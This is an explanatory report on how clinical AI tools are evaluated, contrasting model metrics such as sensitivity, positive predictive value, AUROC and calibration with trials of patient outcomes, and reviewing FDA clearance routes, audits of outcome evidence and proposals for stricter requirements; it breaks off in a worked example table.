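# Evidence requirements for clinical AI: patient outcomes, equivalence and resource use versus model metrics

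## What an evaluation of clinical AI can measure

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns patterns from medical data and that clinicians use to diagnose patients, treat them or write up their care. By late 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 1,200 AI tools, most of them for medical imaging, according to *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025), the report of an expert meeting that the medical journal JAMA convened. Developers usually judge such tools by technical metrics, which measure how well a model's outputs match a reference answer, such as a biopsy result.

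Patients, hospitals and payers also need to know whether people live longer or suffer less when their clinicians use the tool. If patients do no better, the questions are whether they do no worse and whether the hospital saves staff time or money. These questions require different measurements and different kinds of study, and a high score on a technical metric does not answer them.

### What counts as the intervention

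Clinical AI comes in several forms. An image reader examines scans or photographs, such as retinal photographs that may show damage from diabetes. A risk alert pages a nurse when data in a patient's electronic health record suggest sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A language-model adviser answers clinical questions in text. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) discusses one example, AMIE, a research system that lists possible diagnoses for difficult cases. An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note.

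In each of these cases, a hospital adopts more than the model. Angus and colleagues define the intervention as the software plus its "delivery package", meaning the interface and the training that users receive, and the context as the task and the setting. A sepsis alert may work in an emergency department but not on a ward, or in a teaching hospital but not in a community one, because staffing, competing duties and the response to a page differ. If one hospital pages a nurse with the model's score and another displays the same score in a corner of the patient's chart, they are testing different interventions, even though the code is identical.

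Language-model advisers make the description even harder. A sepsis alert has one task, but a doctor may ask an adviser about a rash and later about a drug dose. An adviser's performance on rashes is little evidence of its performance on doses, so evaluators have to state which tasks they tested.

### Technical metrics

*Metrics for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, by Gonzales, Takahashi and colleagues, catalogues 207 metrics of model performance. A reader who knows five of the most common ones can follow most of the argument about clinical AI.

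Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who really have the condition. All three come from a two-by-two table. Take 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the condition (a prevalence of 10%), and a model with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%:

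| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the patient | 90 true positives | 180 false positives | 270 |
| Model does not flag the patient | 10 false negatives | 720 true negatives | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity (90 of 100, or 90%) and specificity (720 of 900, or 80%) are proportions of the column totals. Positive predictive value is a proportion of the top row total (90 of 270, or 33%), so two in three alerts are false. A nurse who answers an alert needs the positive predictive value because she does not yet know whether her patient has the condition.

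Overall accuracy, the share of all patients the model classifies correctly, is 81% in this example, compared with 90% for a program that never flagged anyone.

Positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

With sensitivity and specificity fixed at 90% and 80%, the same model gives very different results in 1,000 patients at each of three prevalences:

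| Prevalence | True positives | False positives | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 198 | 4% |
| 10% | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| 30% | 270 | 140 | 66% |

Real tools show the same drop. *AETHER* describes a system that uses smartphone video to check the blood supply of transplanted tissue. Its sensitivity was 0.83 and its specificity 0.89. With a failing blood supply in 24% of the study's cases, the positive predictive value was 0.71. At a prevalence of 5%, which the developers consider more realistic, it would be about 0.29. Most alarms would then be false, but when the system gave no alarm it would be right about 99% of the time.

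Treating sensitivity and specificity as fixed is a simplification. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) examined a large sample of diagnostic studies and found that higher prevalence was associated with higher sensitivity and lower specificity. One plausible reason is that places with many cases also see more advanced cases, which are easier to detect. A tool moved from a specialist clinic to general practice may therefore miss a larger share of sick patients, in addition to the change in predictive value.

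Many models produce a probability, and someone must choose the threshold above which that probability triggers an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more sick patients but also flags more healthy ones. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking.

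The AUROC covers every threshold, so it can be high even when a detector performs less well at the threshold in use. *A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network* (Mishra, Adam and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, on a large hospital collection of heart tracings. The AUROC was 0.966, but at the threshold the researchers had fixed beforehand, the detector missed about a quarter of the tracings with the arrhythmia (sensitivity 75.3%).

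The AUROC also depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so it can be high even when their size is badly wrong. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk have the condition. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women awaiting surgery, its AUROC was 0.91, but 23% more women had cancer than its probabilities implied. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but even a woman who almost certainly had cancer would then appear to need only conservative surgery.

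None of these metrics accounts for the consequences of an error. Van Calster and colleagues include them through the choice of risk threshold. Recommending advanced surgery at a 10% risk of cancer means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each woman with cancer who gets the right one. At that threshold, ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 women with cancer and 164 of the 460 with benign tumours. Compared with advanced surgery for everyone, it would have spared 296 women the larger operation and missed 20 cancers. At nine to one, the missed cancers offset 180 of the spared operations, leaving a net gain equivalent to 116 spared operations. This weighing is formalised as net benefit, which is closer than the AUROC to what a hospital wants to know. But net benefit is still calculated from stored records, and it assumes that surgeons always follow the model. Van Calster and colleagues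 say there is no AUROC above which a model becomes "useful", and that good discrimination and calibration are not enough to conclude that a model can guide surgery.

### Six levels of evidence

Radiologists faced the same gap between accuracy and benefit decades before AI, when new scanners arrived. *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (Fryback and Thornbury, 1991) arranged the possible evidence in six levels, from the technical quality of the image to costs and benefits for society. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) adapted the levels to software. *Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)* (Boverhof, Redekop and colleagues, 2024) illustrated them with a hypothetical tool that checks stroke patients' brain scans for blocked arteries. The table uses that example.

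| Level | What a study examines | Stroke example | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical quality | Whether the software runs reliably | Consistent processing of brain scans | Technical metric |
| 2. Accuracy | Whether its output is correct | Sensitivity and specificity for blocked arteries | Technical metric |
| 3. Effect on diagnosis | Whether clinicians diagnose differently | Faster or more accurate diagnosis by the radiologist | Process measure |
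| 4. Effect on treatment | Whether patients receive different care | More operations to remove clots | Process measure |
| 5. Patient outcome | Whether patients fare better | Less disability or death | Patient-centred outcome |
| 6. Value to society | Whether the health gained justifies the cost | Cost for each year of healthy life gained | Resource use set against health |

Process measures record what clinicians did. Patient-centred outcomes are what patients experience, such as death, serious illness, loss of function or quality of life. Sensitivity can be a level 2 or level 3 measure, depending on whose sensitivity the study measured. It is a technical metric if the researchers scored the software alone, but describes an effect on diagnosis if they scored radiologists working with and without the software.

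Surrogate outcomes are harder to place in the scheme. Researchers use a surrogate in place of a patient-centred outcome because they think it predicts that outcome. Boverhof and colleagues suggest a reduction in long-term brain damage as the patient outcome for their stroke tool. Damage measured as a volume on a scan would be a surrogate for what the patient experiences, such as whether they can walk and speak. When a surrogate stands in for a level 5 outcome, the strength of the claim depends on how well the surrogate predicts that outcome.

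Resource use means the staff time, tests, treatments, bed days and money that a way of giving care consumes. Researchers can count it in any study of working care, but a count of hours saved reaches level 6 only when they weigh it against patient outcomes. Length of stay is harder to classify. Boverhof and colleagues list it as a patient outcome, and patients do like to go home, but a shorter stay is mainly a saving in bed days and may be good or bad for the patient who leaves early.

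Fryback and Thornbury held that success at each lower level is logically necessary, but never sufficient, for success at the levels above it. It isn't sufficient for AI either, since an accurate stroke reader does nothing for patients if no surgeon is available to remove the clot. The claim that it is necessary holds for tools that work by giving clinicians better information, but it fits an AI scribe poorly, because a scribe can save a doctor an hour a day without changing any diagnosis or treatment. For such a tool, the evidence at level 5 needs to show that patients come to no harm while the hospital saves time.

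Boverhof and colleagues add a seventh level, local efficacy, because results from one hospital may not hold in another with different patients, equipment and workflow. This fits the wider definition of the intervention, since a change of setting can change the effect at every level from accuracy upwards.

### Comparing care with care

Sensitivity, specificity and the AUROC compare an output with the truth. A hospital deciding whether to adopt a tool needs to compare care with care. The general name for such work is comparative effectiveness research, which the Federal Coordinating Council for Comparative Effectiveness Research, in its *Report to the President and the Congress* (2009), defined as research on the benefits and harms of different ways "to prevent, diagnose, treat and monitor health conditions" in real-world settings. The Council contrasted it with efficacy research, which typically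 tests whether a treatment works under ideal conditions. (Fryback and Thornbury used "efficacy" more loosely, for an effect at any of their levels.)

A similar definition in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code requires a comparison of two or more treatments, services or items, including medical devices and diagnostic tools. The relevant outcomes include economic burdens such as out-of-pocket costs, family caregiving and use of health services, so the definition covers resource use as well as health.

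The COURAGE trial, one of the Council's own examples, shows how much a result depends on the comparator, the care against which researchers test the new care. Some patients with heart disease received the best available drug treatment, and others received the same drugs plus a procedure to open narrowed arteries. The procedure does open arteries, but adding it to good drug treatment did not prevent more heart attacks or deaths.

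For clinical AI, the comparator is usually current practice, including the clinician's own judgement. Abdelqader and colleagues point out that a model with an AUROC of 0.85 is less impressive if an existing, free risk score reaches 0.83. They recommend comparing clinicians who have AI support with clinicians who do not. In the two-by-two table, the model flagged 90 of the 100 sick patients. If clinicians would have recognised 85 of the 100 without help, the model can alert them to between 5 and 15 more, depending on how many of the same patients both identify. It also raises 180 false alarms, and patients benefit only if clinicians act on the alerts and the treatment works.

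Comparative trials can test three kinds of claim. A superiority trial tests whether the new care gives better results than the comparator. A non-inferiority trial tests whether the new care is not worse than the comparator by more than a set margin, which is the largest difference that the investigators accept as unimportant. They fix this margin before the trial starts. An equivalence trial tests whether the two differ by less than a set margin in either direction. The right claim depends on what the tool is for. An alert that adds work for nurses is justified only if it improves outcomes, while software that takes over part of a radiologist's reading may be worth having if patients do no worse.

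### Randomisation and the confidence interval

Suppose a hospital offers a sepsis alert to any ward that wants it, and fewer patients then die on the wards that accept. The alert may have saved lives, or those wards may have had more nurses or younger patients. Epidemiologists call it confounding when some other difference between the groups produces all or part of the apparent effect. Analysts can adjust for the differences they have measured, but they cannot be sure they have measured them all.

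Randomisation deals with confounding by letting chance decide who receives the new care. A ward's enthusiasm or a patient's frailty then cannot influence the assignment, so the groups are similar on average, even in characteristics that nobody recorded. For this reason, Angus and colleagues call the randomised trial the standard design for establishing cause in health care. In trials of AI, investigators often cannot randomise individual patients cleanly, because a doctor who learns something from the tool with one patient may apply it to the next. They can instead use cluster randomisation, which assigns all of a clinician's or clinic's patients to the same arm of the trial. The patients in a randomised trial may still be atypical, and Boverhof and colleagues warn that strict entry criteria can limit how far the results apply elsewhere. They also see a place for cohort studies, which follow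 larger groups for longer but need careful analysis to deal with confounding because they do not assign care at random.

Chance still leaves some imbalance between randomised groups, and the confidence interval indicates how much this could affect the result. A 95% confidence interval is a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, calculated by a method that would capture the true value about 95% of the time if the study were repeated many times. If 100 of 1,000 patients in a trial die under usual care and 80 of 1,000 die when clinicians use an alert, the best estimate is 2 fewer deaths per 100 patients. The 95% interval runs from about 4.5 fewer to 0.5 more, so the data are compatible with anything from a large benefit to slight harm. With 10,000 patients in each group and the same death rates, the interval would narrow to between 1.2 and 2.8 fewer deaths per 100.

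The width of a confidence interval depends on the number of independent observations, which can be far smaller than the number of data points. Mishra and colleagues tested their arrhythmia detector on a collection of 173,630 segments of heart tracing from 105 patients. The AUROC was 0.963, with an interval from 0.929 to 0.987. On the large hospital collection the AUROC was almost the same, 0.966, but the interval was much narrower, from 0.965 to 0.967. Segments from one person resemble each other, and the researchers calculated that treating recordings from the same patient as independent would have made the interval for the smaller collection about half as wide as it should be. Patients of the same clinic also resemble each other, so a cluster-randomised trial generally needs more patients than one that randomises individuals. The interval also doesn't account for confounding, so a comparison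 of volunteer wards with reluctant ones can produce a very narrow interval around the wrong answer.

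## Why most evaluations stop at model metrics

A company can usually sell a clinical AI tool in the United States without comparing patients whose clinicians use it with patients whose clinicians do not. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mainly examines how well the software performs, and it does not examine some software at all. Once a tool is on sale, its maker has little commercial reason to pay for a larger study, and nobody else has a clear duty to run one.

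### Routes to the US market

The FDA reviews software that meets the legal definition of a medical device, broadly a product meant to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The agency sorts devices into three classes, from low risk (Class I) to high risk (Class III), according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most AI devices are in Class II, and their makers generally use the 510(k) pathway, named after a section of US device law.

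A 510(k) applicant must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The FDA compares the two devices' intended use, technological characteristics and results in performance tests. Suppose a company has written a program that looks for blocked arteries on stroke patients' brain scans. The company can choose as its predicate an older program with the same purpose, explain that both analyse the same kind of scan, and submit the new program's sensitivity and specificity on stored scans. This is evidence at the first two of Fryback and Thornbury's six levels. The company does not have to show that stroke patients recover better in hospitals that use the program.

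Substantial equivalence is not what an equivalence trial tests: the FDA compares two products, not how patients fare under two kinds of care.

If a device has low or moderate risk but no predicate, its maker can file a De Novo request and must then demonstrate safety and effectiveness without relying on an older product. High-risk devices need premarket approval, for which the company has to produce clinical evidence. Few AI tools take either route. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined 903 devices on the FDA's public list. Of these, 877 had come through 510(k), 22 through De Novo and 2 through premarket approval. (The other two were exempt from 510(k).)

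The predicate may itself have reached the market on limited evidence. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports that a third of the AI devices cleared through 510(k) trace back to devices without AI. Windecker's team adds that FDA rules do not stop a company from citing a predicate that its maker has voluntarily recalled.

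Some products can sensibly be evaluated without measuring patient outcomes. If a program only measures heart volume on a scan, comparing it with an older measuring program may give a buyer most of the information they need. But a program that moves some patients to the front of the queue for treatment can use the same regulatory pathway, even though its value depends on how it affects patients.

### Software the FDA does not review

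Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the legal definition of a device excludes software for administration, for healthy living, for keeping patient records, and for storing or displaying certain data. Angus and colleagues conclude that many of the tools they reviewed, from scheduling programs to AI scribes, are exempt from FDA regulation.

Software that advises clinicians is also exempt if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic device, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley. It must display medical information, and it must support or give recommendations to a health professional. Finally, the professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation and so not have to rely primarily on the software, according to *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), by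 the law firm Arnold & Porter.

These lines produce some odd results. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician and researcher at Berkeley, gave Congress an example in written testimony (Obermeyer (2025), *Lowering the Cost of Healthcare*). The FDA regulates a model as a device if it predicts a condition from the waveform of an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, but a model that predicts the same condition for the same purpose from laboratory results is exempt.

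On 6 January 2026 the FDA reduced its oversight of software that gives a doctor one recommendation instead of several options. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency will now exercise "enforcement discretion", meaning it does not intend to apply its device rules, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter point out that the agency has not defined "clinically appropriate".

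In the same week, the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*. Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* describes these changes as deregulatory. As a result, more software that gives advice can reach hospitals without any outside review, even of its accuracy.

Other federal bodies cover parts of the gap. Angus and colleagues describe two examples, neither of which tests whether users become healthier. A voluntary certification scheme for health record systems covers matters such as transparency and fairness, and the Federal Trade Commission's oversight of consumer wellness apps concentrates on privacy and false advertising.

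### The FDA on real-world performance

In September 2025 the FDA invited comments from the public in a request titled *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World*. The agency wrote that companies evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asked which metrics people use after deployment and how they notice drift, a change in performance as patients, equipment or clinical practice change.

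The request closed on 1 December 2025 and proposed no policy. Its questions also concern how the device performs in use. One covers how to bring clinical outcomes into model updates, but none covers how outcomes differ between patients whose clinicians use the device and patients whose clinicians don't. A manufacturer could therefore answer every question fully without having any comparative evidence.

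According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress ordered the FDA in the 2026 appropriations to report within 90 days on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee the performance and safety of AI devices after deployment. Existing rules already let a company make planned updates under a predetermined change control plan without a new submission.

Generative AI raises a further problem because one product can perform many tasks. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device built on it. On 18 August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on how it might regulate such devices. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*, the paper outlines a "competency assessment" that consists of benchmarking followed by clinical confirmation. This would go beyond model metrics, but how far depends on what the FDA accepts as confirmation.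 Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in the paper and stresses that it is neither draft nor final guidance.

The FDA's main guidance on what companies should submit for AI devices was also unfinished in autumn 2026. The agency published a draft in January 2025, then put the final version on its second-priority list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the final version is now among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, along with a first draft of guidance on generative AI.

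MedTech Dive reports that an FDA pilot called TEMPO lets participating companies collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorisation. One of them, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone with an AI voice agent. TEMPO will yield evidence about patients only if the companies collect outcomes and compare them with those of similar people who did not use the product.

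### How many authorised devices have outcome evidence

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for registered trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to a trial. Of these, 12 had results on the trial registry, 12 had a peer-reviewed publication, and 3 (0.2% of all devices) had a trial whose main endpoint was patient-centred. Of the 34 trials, 28 had accuracy or another surrogate as the main endpoint, and 3 had a process measure such as workflow efficiency.

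The figure of three depends on how the team searched. A program collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's public 510(k) summaries, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They then looked for papers that quoted those numbers. They also searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, for device and manufacturer names combined with words such as "mortality".

The summaries date from the time of clearance, so they cannot list trials that universities start later. The name search can find such a trial only if the paper's indexed record names the product or its maker, and some researchers may write only of "an AI system". The team also acknowledges that it could not open every summary and did not search systematically for unregistered studies.

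The search appears to have missed some radiology trials. The team linked only 3 of 1,059 radiology devices to a trial, whereas an earlier review, *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024), found 11 randomised trials in radiology published by November 2023. Some of those 11 may not have tested an FDA-authorised product, so the two counts do not contradict each other, but three looks low. A smaller problem is that the article calls its 34 trials prospective, but its own table classes four of them as retrospective.

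Even if the search missed nine out of every ten devices with a patient-outcome trial, the true number would be 30, or about 2% of the total. The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that very few devices have undergone such a trial, but it does not establish the exact figure of three that the title implies.

It is also unclear how many of the 1,357 devices should have an outcome trial. The FDA's list includes hardware with an AI component, such as a family of Siemens PET/CT scanners that Lin and colleagues cite from an earlier version of the list. Few people would demand a mortality trial for one software feature of a scanner. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not systematically record each device's risk class or how independently it acts, so their data cannot be used to estimate what share of the tools that influence treatment lack outcome evidence. They also did not examine devices without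 AI, which may lack outcome evidence too.

Two older audits covered only what companies had disclosed in the public summaries at authorisation. Lin and colleagues read the summaries of 691 devices, and Windecker and colleagues read those of 903. Because both teams worked from the same FDA list, many devices appear in both audits, and the counts should not be added together. Both teams also calculated their percentages for randomised trials from only part of their samples.

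| Audit | Devices and cut-off date | Devices with a randomised trial | Devices with patient outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691, to July 2023 | 6 (1.6% of the 368 with a stated study design; 0.9% of all 691) | 3 (0.4%) |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903, to August 2024 | 12 (2.4% of the 505 with a clinical performance study; 1.3% of all 903) | Not counted |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357, to December 2025 | Not counted separately | 3 (0.2%) |

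Lin's team counted three devices as having patient outcomes, but its definition included vital signs as well as survival, and a blood pressure reading is at best a surrogate outcome.

Missing information limits both of the older audits. In Windecker's sample, companies said they had done no clinical performance study for 218 devices, and did not say whether they had done one for another 180. Of the 505 devices with a study, 259 had summaries that did not give the study's design. The other 246 summaries described 193 retrospective studies, 41 prospective studies without randomisation and 12 randomised trials.

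The technical metrics are often not public either. Lin and colleagues found sensitivity in 166 of the 691 summaries (24%) and an area under the curve in 43 (6%). The FDA may have received more than the companies published, but a hospital comparing two products has only the published information.

### What randomised trials choose to measure

Randomised trials of clinical AI do not always measure how patients fare. Han and colleagues reviewed 86 randomised trials of AI in clinical practice, published between 2018 and November 2023. The main endpoint in 46 of them (54%) was diagnostic yield or performance, such as the number of abnormalities doctors found. Results were favourable in 70 trials (81%), but 54 trials took place at a single centre and the median trial had 359 patients. The reviewers also suspected publication bias, in which trials with disappointing results are less likely to be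 published.

Gastroenterology accounts for most of the accuracy endpoints. Han's team found 37 trials in this specialty, all of software that analyses video to assist the doctor, for instance by pointing out possible growths during a bowel examination. All but one used diagnostic yield or performance as the main endpoint, and four research groups or companies ran 24 of the 37. Outside gastroenterology, 10 of 49 trials (about 20%) used this kind of main endpoint.

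But only some of the other trials measured what patients experience. One recorded pain after surgery. Some tested whether patients spent more time with their blood pressure or blood glucose in a target range, which is a surrogate outcome. Another counted how often cancer doctors talked with their patients about serious illness, which is a process measure.

An accuracy endpoint can be a reasonable choice. Han and colleagues suggest that a paired study may be better than a randomised trial for testing the accuracy of software that reads still images. In a paired study, researchers assess each patient's image with and without the software, so differences between patients cannot distort the comparison. Paired studies do not work for bowel examinations because doctors usually remove a growth when they find it, so researchers have to randomise patients even to measure detection. But finding more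 growths helps patients only if it prevents cancers, and most of the trials in this group did not make cancer prevention their main question.

Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, searched for trials up to January 2026 and included 54. They rated 40 as positive (74%, close to Han's 81%), 9 as neutral, 4 as mixed and 1 as negative. But their "clinical" outcomes include diagnostic accuracy as well as symptoms, quality of life and death, so a positive clinical result may mean only that doctors detected more. They also selected trials differently from Han, and 22 of the 54 tested software that converses with people or adapts to them, such as chatbots that coach patients with chronic illness. Their figures therefore cannot show whether the share of accuracy endpoints has fallen since 2023.

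Ceccarelli and colleagues also apply the broad label to earlier work, writing that most of Han's 86 trials reported improvements in clinical outcomes. But more than half of those trials had diagnostic yield or performance as their main endpoint, according to Han's own figures. Someone who read only the later summary would think the evidence for patient benefit was much stronger than it is.

Reviews of single specialties give a similar impression. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, from August 2026, concludes that these systems demonstrably change what clinicians do, but that evidence of an effect on patient outcomes is much more limited. In cardiology, where trials can count deaths and hospital admissions, *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* found no trial that collected patients' own reports of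 their health.

### Cost, incentives and responsibility

Accuracy studies take little time or money because the data already exist. In an afternoon, a company can run its model on stored scans with known diagnoses, and relatively few scans are enough. Lin and colleagues found a median sample of 300 among the summaries that reported one. If 100 of 300 scans show disease and the model flags 90 of these, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 83% to 94%, which is precise enough for many purposes.

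Measuring outcomes requires far more patients than measuring model performance, because most patients do well or badly whatever the software does. If an alert lowered deaths from 10% to 8%, a large effect for software, investigators would need about 3,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They would also have to install the alert, train staff and follow every patient. Angus and colleagues warn that collecting outcomes can cost more than developing the tool. Investigators may then give up on the evaluation or confine it to an academic hospital.

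Evaluation is even harder when the event is rare. Researchers had to enrol more than 400,000 people and set up a nationwide telehealth service to find out whether a smartwatch tool could identify atrial fibrillation. The study had a single group, so it described how the tool performed but did not compare the health of users and non-users.

Some outcomes also take a long time to measure. One important endpoint in breast screening is the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. *ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations on AI metrics, notes that collecting such data may take years. By then the company may have replaced the version that the trial tested.

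Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that the market also rewards speed. Start-ups run on short funding cycles, and investors value them far more for milestones such as FDA clearance than for evidence of benefit. After clearance, an outcome trial offers a company little immediate return, and a negative result could hurt it. The team adds that insurers cover cleared devices regardless of outcome evidence, although Angus and colleagues report that most uses of AI tools are not reimbursed.

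Hospitals could change these incentives by refusing to buy tools without outcome evidence. They do hesitate over many clinical tools, and Angus and colleagues think this is mainly because the tools do not seem worth their cost. But about 90% of US health systems already use some AI in imaging, and an alert built into a hospital's existing record system can seem cheap to switch on. Sellers of scheduling and billing software rely on customer testimonials, and peer-reviewed evaluations of these products are rare.

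It is also unclear who is responsible for studying outcomes. For a tool that needs FDA review, the developer does the initial evaluation, which need not cover health effects. For an exempt tool, the developer tends to test whatever it advertises. A company that sells an app to consumers may measure how many subscribers stay, and one that sells billing software may measure revenue. Government grants pay for some studies, but far from all.

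Hospitals have the patients and records needed to evaluate clinical AI, but often lack the money and statisticians. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, has said he does not believe any US health system can validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. Angus and colleagues examined the monitoring standards that various bodies have proposed for hospitals. All of them focus on safety and following procedures, and none explains how to determine whether patients do better. Angus and colleagues see this as a tacit assumption that effectiveness needs no proof, or that premarket tests have already proved it.

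### The dispute over what to require

Abulibdeh and colleagues want rules that require outcome evidence, in three phases modelled on drug development. Before clearance, a company would test its model on past data from diverse patients and report the patients' demographics. Around the time of clearance, it would run a prospective study of at least 500 patients in working clinics, with endpoints for safety and usability. After clearance, it would run a trial at several centres with at least 2,000 patients, patient-centred endpoints and planned subgroup analyses.

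Supporters of a phased evidence requirement point to what has happened without one. Developers of new drugs and high-risk devices must produce clinical evidence before they can sell their products, and they do, while AI companies mostly don't have to and hardly any have. Phasing also partly answers the objection that trials keep useful tools from patients, because the expensive trial comes after clearance. But many patients will then have received care with the tool before anyone knows whether it helps.

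The plan's weakness is that it applies its thresholds uniformly. The team defends the threshold of 500 by observing that most existing trials fall below it, but that doesn't show how many patients a particular question requires. The threshold of 2,000 has a similar problem. With 1,000 patients in each group, a trial of the alert would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a drop in deaths from 10% to 8%. For a feature that sharpens scans, a trial of 2,000 patients may be a waste of money. Tying the trial's size and endpoint to the company's claim would avoid both errors.

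Angus and colleagues agree that tools should have outcome evidence, but they call it "quite impractical" to make randomised trials the default, at least as researchers now conduct them. A tool's effect varies with how and where it is delivered, so nobody can evaluate it fully until hospitals are using it, and each tool might need several trials. With so many new tools, the cost would be prohibitive.

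One proposal is to make evaluation cheaper and then routine. Developers, hospitals, regulators and patients would share responsibility over the whole life of a tool. Researchers would develop faster methods, including trials that run inside the electronic health record and roll-outs that give wards the tool in random order. A national network of health systems would supply the data. The proposal also includes incentives, probably including federal money. The precedent is a law under which about $35 billion of federal spending helped bring electronic health records to more than 97% of hospitals within a decade.

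The evaluation network does not exist yet, and the tools are already in use. Companies and hospitals that face no requirement can wait for the infrastructure indefinitely. Some of the cheaper study designs are also weaker. If a hospital compares its death rate before and after it installs an alert, a new staffing policy in the same month could account for the whole difference. Angus and colleagues acknowledge that studies without randomisation often need extra data and considerable statistical skill, which most hospitals lack.

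The two groups disagree less about randomisation than their language suggests. Angus and colleagues object to slow, expensive, single-purpose trials, but note that insurers and other industries routinely use randomisation to test their business software. A trial could satisfy both groups if a hospital switched on an alert in a randomly chosen half of its wards and took the outcomes from its own records. They differ mainly over whether the law should require such trials.

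Obermeyer told Congress that the FDA should focus on whether a model predicts what its maker says it predicts, and should test this on data that represent the whole population and are new to the model. The FDA or a professional society could hold the data and publish the scores. He also proposed that Congress exempt all predictive algorithms from device regulation if they meet performance and safety standards suited to their risk.

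Obermeyer makes a good argument against the present system. He says clearance costs nearly $1 million and takes months or years, yet often leaves buyers with results from small datasets at single sites. The gaps that Lin and Windecker found in the public summaries support this. A public test on unseen data would be faster, would let buyers compare products directly, and would expose models that have merely memorised quirks of their training data. It could also reveal that a model works worse for one racial group than for another, and it would open the market to groups without investors. Obermeyer's own laboratory has a model that predicts sudden cardiac death from an ECG, and he says the laboratory would have to form a company just to raise the money for clearance. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has proposed a separate legal framework for models that academic medical centres build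 and use themselves, as RAPS reports in *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

But Obermeyer's test would still measure only accuracy, and he concedes in a footnote that a randomised trial is needed to learn how a tool affects patients' health. His own model illustrates why. He says that two-thirds of implanted defibrillators, devices that stop a fatal heart rhythm with a shock, never fire, and that a better prediction of risk would put them in the right patients. A test on unseen ECGs could show that the model ranks patients correctly by risk, but not that doctors would act on the ranking or that the patients they newly chose for surgery would live longer. Obermeyer also disclosed a commercial interest as co-founder of Dandelion Health, a company that evaluates heart-related AI with the American Heart Association. His test could replace the first of Abulibdeh's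 three phases and would probably improve on it, but it would not answer the question that the third phase addresses.

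## How an accurate output can fail to help a patient

Obermeyer's model may correctly predict that a patient is at high risk of sudden cardiac death, but the prediction doesn't help the patient unless a doctor sees it, believes it and implants a defibrillator. The defibrillator then saves the patient's life only if it works and the patient's heart would otherwise have stopped.

### From output to outcome

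Any tool that works through clinicians' decisions helps a patient only if someone sees the output, believes it and acts on it, the action works, and the patient would not have done well anyway.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients have a condition. Clinicians recognise it in 70 of them without help and in 85 with an AI tool, so sensitivity rises from 70% to 85%. They treat only 60% of the patients they recognise, because some alerts arrive when nobody is free, some clinicians doubt the output and some patients decline. Treatment lowers the risk of a bad outcome, such as a stroke, from 30% to 20%.

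| Step | Assumption | Patients per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | Prevalence of 10% | 100 |
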